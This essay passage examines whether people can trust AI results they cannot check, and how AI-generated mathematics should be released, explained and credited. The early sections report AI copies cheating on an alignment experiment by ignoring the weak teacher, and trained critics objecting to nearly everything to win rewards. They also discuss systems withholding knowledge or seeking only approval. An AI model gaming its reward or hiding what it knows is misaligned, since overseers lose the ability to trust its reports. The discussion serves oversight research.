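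Some of the copies also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. The researchers caught this because they could still follow the copies' work. Anthropic warns that later systems might produce an "alien science" whose methods people can't check. The score also depended on knowing the true answers, which wouldn't be available for a task that nobody can judge.

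### A plan that nobody can check in advance

Suppose an AI system recommends ending malaria in a region by releasing mosquitoes with a gene that spreads through the wild population and makes it die out. Biologists can test the gene in cages, but not its effects across half a continent over 20 years, and nobody could undo the release.

The system could supply a formal proof that the mosquito population will fall by 99% within ten years. But the proof would be about a set of equations. If the equations leave out a second species that breeds with the first, the proof may be valid and the prediction wrong. People would have to check that the formal statement describes the real mosquitoes, which Lean can't do.

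Even in pure mathematics, a formal proof can fail to establish the result it seems to prove. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes two attempts to formalise OpenAI's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős. In one, an automated system filled gaps with placeholders that the computer accepted but that proved nothing. The other was complete only because it assumed the two deepest results it needed. Experts could spot these problems because they knew what the proof should contain.

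A correct prediction about the mosquitoes also wouldn't settle whether to release them. Bats and fish might lose a source of food, and neighbouring countries might object. Someone could add "and no serious harm will follow" to the statement, but they would then have to define serious harm, and the proof wouldn't cover anything the definition left out.

The system may also fail to report something it has learned. For example, it may have inferred from millions of insect surveys that another species is likely to move in and spread a different disease. If nobody asks about that species, the proof about malaria won't cover it. Even a general question such as "Will this cause harm?" may not get an honest answer.

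Paul Christiano and colleagues named this problem eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose developers train the system to answer questions about 1,000 past projects whose results people have studied. The system could score perfectly either by reporting the information it has or by predicting what the human examiners would conclude. Both methods give the same answers wherever the examiners are right, so developers can't tell from the scores which one the system has learned. The answers differ only where people are mistaken, which is where the system's information would be most useful.

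Debate could help, because the opponent would have a reason to mention the other species. But the judge would then need evidence for the warning. Theories of debate usually assume that an AI is better than people at computing, and that it can break a long computation into small steps. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the AI's advantage is more likely to come from facts it has learned about the world that people haven't. If the warning rests on a faint pattern across millions of surveys, no single record will prove it, and the judge may have to wait to see whether the disease appears.

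### Can a system be accurate, trusted and human-level?

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, proved that no AI system can have all three of these properties. Their definitions are stricter than the everyday words suggest:

- A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- It is *trusted* if people assume that it is accurate.
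- It is *human-level* if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

The proof adapts an argument Turing used in the 1930s. Imagine a system, A, that answers "yes", "no" or "don't know" when asked whether a program always stops. Someone writes a program, G, that runs A to check whether G itself always stops. G then runs forever if A answers "yes" and stops at once if A gives any other answer.

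If A answers "yes", that G stops, the answer is false because G then runs forever. "No" is also false, because G then stops. An accurate A must therefore answer "don't know", and G stops. Anyone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that G stops, an answer A can never give. So A can't solve a problem that a person can, and isn't human-level.

People fail a similar test. Anna cannot correctly answer the question "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" If she says "no", she is wrong because she has just answered "no", and if she says "yes", she is wrong because she hasn't. She can avoid a wrong answer only by staying silent, and then everyone else can correctly say that the answer is no. This doesn't make Anna less intelligent than her friends, each of whom would fail a version of the question about themselves.

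Trust also plays a smaller part in the theorem than the paper's title suggests. An accurate A can't answer correctly about G whether or not anybody trusts it. Trusting A only lets people prove the answer themselves. The theorem also doesn't show that reliable systems have to be weak in general. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. A different system could answer the question about A's program, though it would fail on a program written about itself.

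No current system is accurate in this sense, because they all make mistakes. A variant of the theorem covers systems whose probabilities are never off by more than 25 percentage points. For any such system that always finishes its work, there is a program that stops at least 99% of the time, but the system always answers "don't know" about it.

The version of the theorem most relevant to safety is about checking whether programs ever do something harmful. No accurate and trusted checker can approve every program that people can prove harmless. But an overseer can refuse to run any program the checker doesn't approve. This would exclude some harmless programs but let in no harmful ones, so an imperfect checker can still be useful.

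### Check the work, trust the system or don't build it

One response is to rely on advanced systems only for work that people or trusted programs can check. Park wants AI systems to state the claims behind important decisions in a machine-checkable form, but admits that a valid proof can still rest on false premises or address the wrong question. In the malaria case, the system could design the gene and predict the results of cage tests, but people would decide whether to go ahead with the release.

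The best reply is that many of the most valuable decisions have no certificate. A company or country that let its systems make those decisions might also gain an advantage over one that didn't. People can make some plans easier to check, for example by starting on a remote island with a gene that dies out after a few generations, and by having the system state its predictions beforehand. They would then have to take less of the plan on trust, but still some of it.

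Another response is to train systems to care about what people want, then rely on their judgement where nobody can check it. Burns and colleagues suggest this might work because a capable model probably already has a good idea of what people want. A model that can write complicated code should also be able to tell whether the code does what the user asked. Training might only have to bring this knowledge out. Patients already rely on their surgeons' values in this way, since few could follow a surgeon's reasoning in full.

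However, other surgeons could follow a surgeon's reasoning and would notice if something was wrong. When nobody can follow a system's reasoning, the evidence that it has good values comes from cases people can judge, and a system that aimed only for approval would behave well in those too. Training can also teach something different from what developers ask for. In the mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but those critics learned to object to nearly everything because they were rewarded for winning.

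Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and they want an international agreement to prevent it. Barrett and colleagues used this argument to test their method for assessing decision-makers' understanding. They observe that knowing one can't understand a highly advanced system may itself be useful. A decision-maker who can't explain why a release would be safe has a reason to refuse it.

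Refusing to build superintelligence has drawbacks too. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, and a ban would rule out any help a superintelligence could give in ending it. The ban would also have to hold in every country able to build one. I think the strongest objection is that a ban based on performance would prohibit fast human-like systems, whose reasoning people could learn to follow, along with systems whose reasoning they couldn't. Supporters can reply that nobody yet knows how to tell, before building a superintelligence, which kind it will be.

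## How can results be shared, with and without an explanation people can follow?

In 1535 Niccolò Tartaglia, a mathematics teacher in Venice, won a public contest by solving all 30 of the equations his rival had set. They were cubic equations such as x³ + 6x = 20, and hardly anyone else knew a general method for them. Anyone could check an answer. If x is 2, then x³ + 6x is 8 + 12, which is 20. But people couldn't learn from the answers how to solve the next equation, so they still needed Tartaglia to solve it.

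Four years later Tartaglia told Gerolamo Cardano the method, on condition that Cardano kept it secret. Within about a year, Cardano's assistant Lodovico Ferrari had built on it to solve equations containing x⁴. Cardano then learned that someone else had discovered the cubic method before Tartaglia, and in 1545 he published both methods, so readers could solve cubics without asking him or Tartaglia.

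### Four things to hand over

An AI company with a new result can share an explanation of why it works, a certificate that it is correct, a working product such as a drug or a program, or access to the system that found it. Tartaglia's answers were certificates. A printed list of solutions would have been a product, and sending Tartaglia equations to solve would have been access. The table shows what people can do on their own with each of these four.

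| What people receive | Use the result | Check it | Repair it | Extend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An explanation | Yes, if they have the materials | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A certificate | Yes, where knowing that it is correct is enough | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| A working product | Yes | By testing it | By trial and error | By trial and error |
| Access to the system | While the owner allows it | If the system supplies a certificate or an explanation | By asking the system | By asking the system |

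These answers are rough. Someone who knows exactly how a computer chip works still can't make one without a factory. Readers may be able to work out an explanation from a formal proof, as people are now trying to do with the Riemann hypothesis. Access to the system lets users ask it for the other three, which can make it seem the most generous option, but the owner can change the system, raise the price or switch it off.

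### A drug that works for unknown reasons

Suppose an AI system designs a drug for a deadly lung infection. In a trial, 3,000 patients take the drug and 3,000 get the standard treatment. Within two years, 300 of the patients who took the drug die, compared with 450 of those who got the standard treatment. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but nobody can explain why the drug works.

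Any factory with the formula and the right equipment could still make the drug, and doctors could prescribe it. Other hospitals could check the result by running their own trials.

But a trial can easily miss rare harms. If the drug causes kidney failure in one patient in 10,000, there is only a 26% chance that any of the 3,000 patients will get it. Once a million people have taken the drug, it will have caused about 100 cases of kidney failure. An explanation might have shown doctors that the drug blocks an enzyme the kidneys also use, and they would then have tested patients' kidneys from the start.

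It would be even harder to redesign the drug if bacteria evolved resistance, as they often do. Chemists who know which protein a drug attacks can look at how that protein has changed and alter the drug to fit. Without an explanation, they could make and test hundreds of variants or ask the AI system for a new drug. They would also have to guess whether the drug would work on a related infection.

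Medicine has often used treatments before anyone could explain how they worked. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't show until 1971 that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. His finding also explained why aspirin can damage the stomach, since some prostaglandins protect its lining. Chemists later designed drugs to relieve pain while sparing the stomach. Merck withdrew one of them, Vioxx, in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks, so treatments still need testing even when there is an explanation for how they work.

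Patients could use aspirin for 72 years without an explanation of how it worked because it was a simple chemical that many companies could make. But if a treatment depended on an AI system choosing a new dose for each patient every morning, hospitals could no longer provide it once the company switched the system off.

### Tao's five stages

Producing an explanation takes work. Tao divides the path from an open mathematical problem to shared knowledge into five stages. AI speeds up the first enormously, and Tao expects backlogs to form before each of the other four.

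| Stage | What has to happen | Expected backlog |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a proof | A person or an AI system solves the problem | None |
| Verifying it | Experts or a program such as Lean confirm that it is correct | Proofs that nobody has checked |
| Explaining it | Someone writes a clear account | Checked proofs with no readable version |
| Accepting it | Referees and other mathematicians digest it and start to use it | Readable papers waiting for volunteer referees |
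| Making it standard | Textbook authors and others find its best form and connect it to the rest of the field | Published results that nobody has worked into the theory |

Suppose AI systems find 100 proofs a month, while mathematicians can verify 80, write up 40 and referee 10. After a year, 240 proofs will be waiting for verification, 480 for a write-up and 360 for a referee, for a total of 1,080. If Lean raises the number of verified proofs to 100 a month, none will wait for verification, but the total will still be 1,080 because the extra 240 will be waiting for a write-up instead.

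Some queues of unchecked proofs already exist. Tao points to a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős that has dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but for a substantial number, no expert has volunteered to check the proof, and some submitters say they aren't qualified to check it themselves.

Finding proofs has also become very cheap. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from earlier in 2026, puts the total cost of the text its model generated to solve ten research problems at roughly $2,000. That is about $200 per problem, less than many mathematicians earn in a day. Specialists can easily spend weeks working through one difficult proof.

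The last stage is the slowest, and Tao considers it the most valuable. Many applications become possible only after people have fully digested a theory. AI systems also depend on this stage, since they learned mathematics from the textbooks and papers it produced.

Tao suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He calls a proof that nobody can explain "incomplete", even if a computer has verified it. Applied strictly, this rule would have kept the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis private, and outsiders like Rubinstein couldn't have started writing guides to it. A milder version might let people release unexplained proofs as data but reserve the status and credit of a published paper for those who can explain them.

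### OpenAI's release of 6 October

In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI announced on 21 September that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems. OpenAI had already approached some mathematicians about setting up an advisory board. With the company's agreement, they instead formed the independent Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members are unpaid and have no power over what any company does.

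AGMAI asked mathematicians how AI companies should release AI-generated mathematical results and received more than 600 replies. Its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, came out on 29 September 2026. The first is that companies should stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers can't use. If a company does produce important results, AGMAI recommends releasing them as soon as possible. If nobody understands them yet, the company should help pay for the work of understanding them, but mathematicians should direct that work.

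A week later OpenAI released its results. The table compares what the group asked for with what the company did, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Refused |
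| Use scholarly archives that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, while looking for alternatives run by the community |
| Formalise the proofs as far as possible | Formalised "many" of them in Lean and promised more |
| Publish the reasoning, time and cost for each result | Published ten summaries of reasoning and estimates of the computing used |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Said it had tried about 4,000 problems |
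| Support human understanding through existing nonprofits | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

When OpenAI announced the release, it did not say what share of the proofs had Lean versions. Accounts also differ on the number of results. TechSpot reported 722 papers in 372 groups the next day, while Hunt (2026), in *OpenAI Says Exponential Time Hypothesis Falls to 377 Math Results*, gave 377 on 26 October. The three results that OpenAI announced that day would only bring the total to 375. OpenAI's repository has a procedure for revising papers, so the company most likely added or split a few groups after the first day.

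Either figure means about one group of results for every 11 problems attempted. This is useful to know because a company that published only its successes would make its system look far more reliable than it is. But the ten summaries of the model's reasoning cover less than 3% of the groups. For the rest, readers know what the model proved but have little idea how it found the proofs.

OpenAI defended its refusal to stop by saying it needs to keep testing its internal models to develop better tools for scientists. It also said it was working towards releasing the model. TechSpot reports that some mathematicians doubt they can build on the results without the model, so releasing it would address part of the complaint.

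Other mathematicians rejected the whole approach. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It also objected that mathematicians had not asked for this work. That complaint is reasonable, since OpenAI expects them to spend years explaining its results, but it doesn't make the theorems less useful to anyone who needs them.

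### "Raw research data"

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. One proved the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus, and with it the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Another disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about the minimum time needed to solve certain logic puzzles. The third concerned quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together.

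This time OpenAI presented its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" rather than as finished papers, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. It asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would each organise a group to understand a result. The experts recommended a different way of releasing each one. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, reports that OpenAI had already given the experts the work when it made the announcement. OpenAI delayed releasing the physics materials, so for a while other physicists had only the announcement to discuss and couldn't check the argument.

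Describing an unexplained proof as "raw research data" comes close to accepting Tao's point that it is unfinished. Other sciences also distinguish data from theory, and a telescope may record more data in one night than astronomers can study in a year. The comparison is less convincing on credit, because astronomers choose what to observe and can usually publish the discovery themselves, whereas the shepherds are explaining an answer that OpenAI's model has already found.

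### Who gets credit for explaining?

Explaining someone else's result has rarely won mathematicians jobs or prizes. If that doesn't change, few of them will want to clear the backlog.

Mathematicians had begun to work on this before the October releases. Sixteen of them published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics in June, and Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* reports that it had more than 130 signatories at publication. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it. Tao quotes four of its 23 recommendations, under which mathematicians should:

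- disclose the tools they used;
- make their papers easier to review, for instance by including formal proofs;
- give credit and responsibility only to people;
- make an effort to find and cite the sources of ideas that AI tools use without attribution.

Tao adds that mathematicians should give less prestige to whoever proves something first and more to those who explain, referee and organise.

Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) gives university departments advice from thirty-two mathematicians in universities, government and industry, who met on 22 and 23 October. They want hiring committees to treat turning an AI proof of an important result into readable mathematics as a real contribution. They also recommend that papers using a theorem cite the account that will help readers most, even if it isn't the first. This would reward clear writing, because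 citations affect careers.

Under the Harvard recommendations, a paper's authors must together understand it in detail unless they clearly divide up the roles, and a computer check does not replace this responsibility. The recommendations also suggest that departments might let job applicants leave out their research plans. This would appeal to young mathematicians because someone else could use an AI system to solve the problems in a published plan first.

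New rules for credit won't end the shortage of readers, though. AI systems will probably write more of the explanations, but people will still have to read them to understand the results.

### Who gains from an explanation?

Once somebody has explained a result clearly, others can teach it and build on it, and its discoverer has little control over what they do with it. For example, Ferrari built on Tartaglia's result in his work on equations with x⁴, which Tartaglia neither asked for nor took part in.

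If nobody can explain a result, the obvious way to get another is to ask the system again. The system's owner can then decide who may ask, what they pay and which questions it will answer. In the drug example, the owner would profit from selling the drug, and again from selling its replacement when the bacteria became resistant. A country that got many of its medicines and much of its software this way could find it very hard to refuse the owner's terms.

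Companies can reduce this dependence by giving more people access. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, OpenAI offers 100,000 researchers free use of its frontier models, arguing that a few companies shouldn't keep the benefits of AI to themselves. The company doubled the number to 200,000 in November, according to its news page, *Science*. This helps researchers who couldn't otherwise afford the models, but if the offer ended, work that had come to rely on it would suffer. Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026) want infrastructure designed around academic needs so that mathematicians keep their intellectual autonomy.

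Products and certificates of correctness can spread widely without an explanation. A Lean proof is easy to copy, and anyone can check it on their own computer. Once any patent has expired, a factory that has never dealt with the AI company can use a drug's formula just as well. Most people already rely on and benefit from medicines, engines and software that they can't explain.

In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász defends AI discoveries on similar grounds. He imagines cancer researchers who value the slow human process of running experiments and so refuse a cure that AI could find in weeks. He says the public would be appalled, and argues that if mathematical problems matter to the public too, anyone who wants to keep AI from working on them should explain what the public gains.

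This is a persuasive argument against banning the use of AI to solve problems, but it doesn't show that explanations are unimportant. A cancer patient benefits from a cure without understanding it, whereas the main benefit of most theorems in pure mathematics, as Rav argued, is the ideas in their proofs. Juhász himself relies on this when he says that a checkable proof people can *read* gives them new techniques to study and generalise.

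How much people depend on a result's owner also has more to do with who controls the result than with whether they can understand it. Tartaglia's method was easy enough for Cardano to learn, but people needed Tartaglia as long as he kept it secret. An unexplained program that anyone may copy and run, on the other hand, leaves its users fairly independent until it breaks. Dependence is worst when only the owner's system can repair a result and no competing system can do the same job.

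### Chiang's human scientists

The writer Ted Chiang imagined where this might lead in a very short story published in *Nature* in 2000 and later titled *The Evolution of Human Science*. In the story, written as a journal editorial, "metahumans" who are far more intelligent than ordinary people have taken over research. They share their findings through a direct brain-to-brain link that ordinary people can't use, and human journals print translations that baffle even the best human scientists.

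In the story, human scientists have stopped doing original research and become interpreters. Some study the translations, while others take metahuman devices apart to learn the principles behind them. Critics think this is a waste of time, like learning to smelt bronze when steel tools are easy to buy. The editorial defends the work partly because metahumans don't share ordinary people's concerns, so human researchers might notice uses that metahumans have overlooked.

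In Chiang's story, people receive excellent products from the metahumans but poor explanations. They are not badly off, but they no longer decide the direction of scientific research. This can happen even if the products are free and the metahumans mean well.

Mathematicians who write guides to AI proofs already do something similar to the interpreters in Chiang's story. They have more reason for hope, because AI companies can train their systems to write for people, and experts can learn the ideas they have extracted so far. The metahumans in the story had little reason to make themselves clear, and an AI company may not have much reason to make its systems clear either if customers pay only for answers.

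### When should a result stay secret?

Some results are dangerous because they would work for anyone. If an AI system found a way to make a virus deadlier, publishing a clear explanation would be worse than publishing nothing, because a terrorist who understood the method could repair and extend it.

It is sometimes possible to share a certificate while keeping the method secret. Suppose a system found a fast way to factor huge numbers. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on this being difficult. The company could publish the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers issued as a challenge. Anyone could check them by multiplying, as Cole's audience did, and banks would know that they had to replace their encryption, but the factors wouldn't show criminals how to find others. (They would show criminals that there was something to look for, so the company would do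 better to warn banks and governments privately first.)

The people who maintain a program need to know exactly what a flaw is to fix it, but everyone else can learn the details later. Google's security researchers usually give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. AI systems that find flaws faster than programmers can fix them will make these deadlines harder to set.

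A lack of explanation is a weaker reason for secrecy, and how much weight it deserves depends on whether people could undo the harm if something went wrong. Nobody could recall the gene-altered mosquitoes after releasing them, so it makes sense to hold them back until biologists have a much better idea of what would happen. But doctors can stop prescribing a drug. If 20,000 people a year caught the lung infection, and the drug saved five more lives per 100 patients than the standard treatment, about 1,000 more people would die during a year spent waiting for an explanation. It would be better to release the drug and watch patients closely for unexpected harm.

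There is little reason to keep most theorems secret. AGMAI notes that OpenAI at first announced that it had many results without giving details. Until 6 October, a graduate student could have been working on a problem without knowing that OpenAI's model had solved it. If OpenAI had published the list of solved problems straight away, even before the proofs were readable, such students could have decided whether to carry on.

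Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company is keeping a result secret for safety or for profit. Companies could show withheld results in confidence to experts who have no stake in the decision. AGMAI could be a model for such a panel, but it can only give advice, and OpenAI has already declined its first request.
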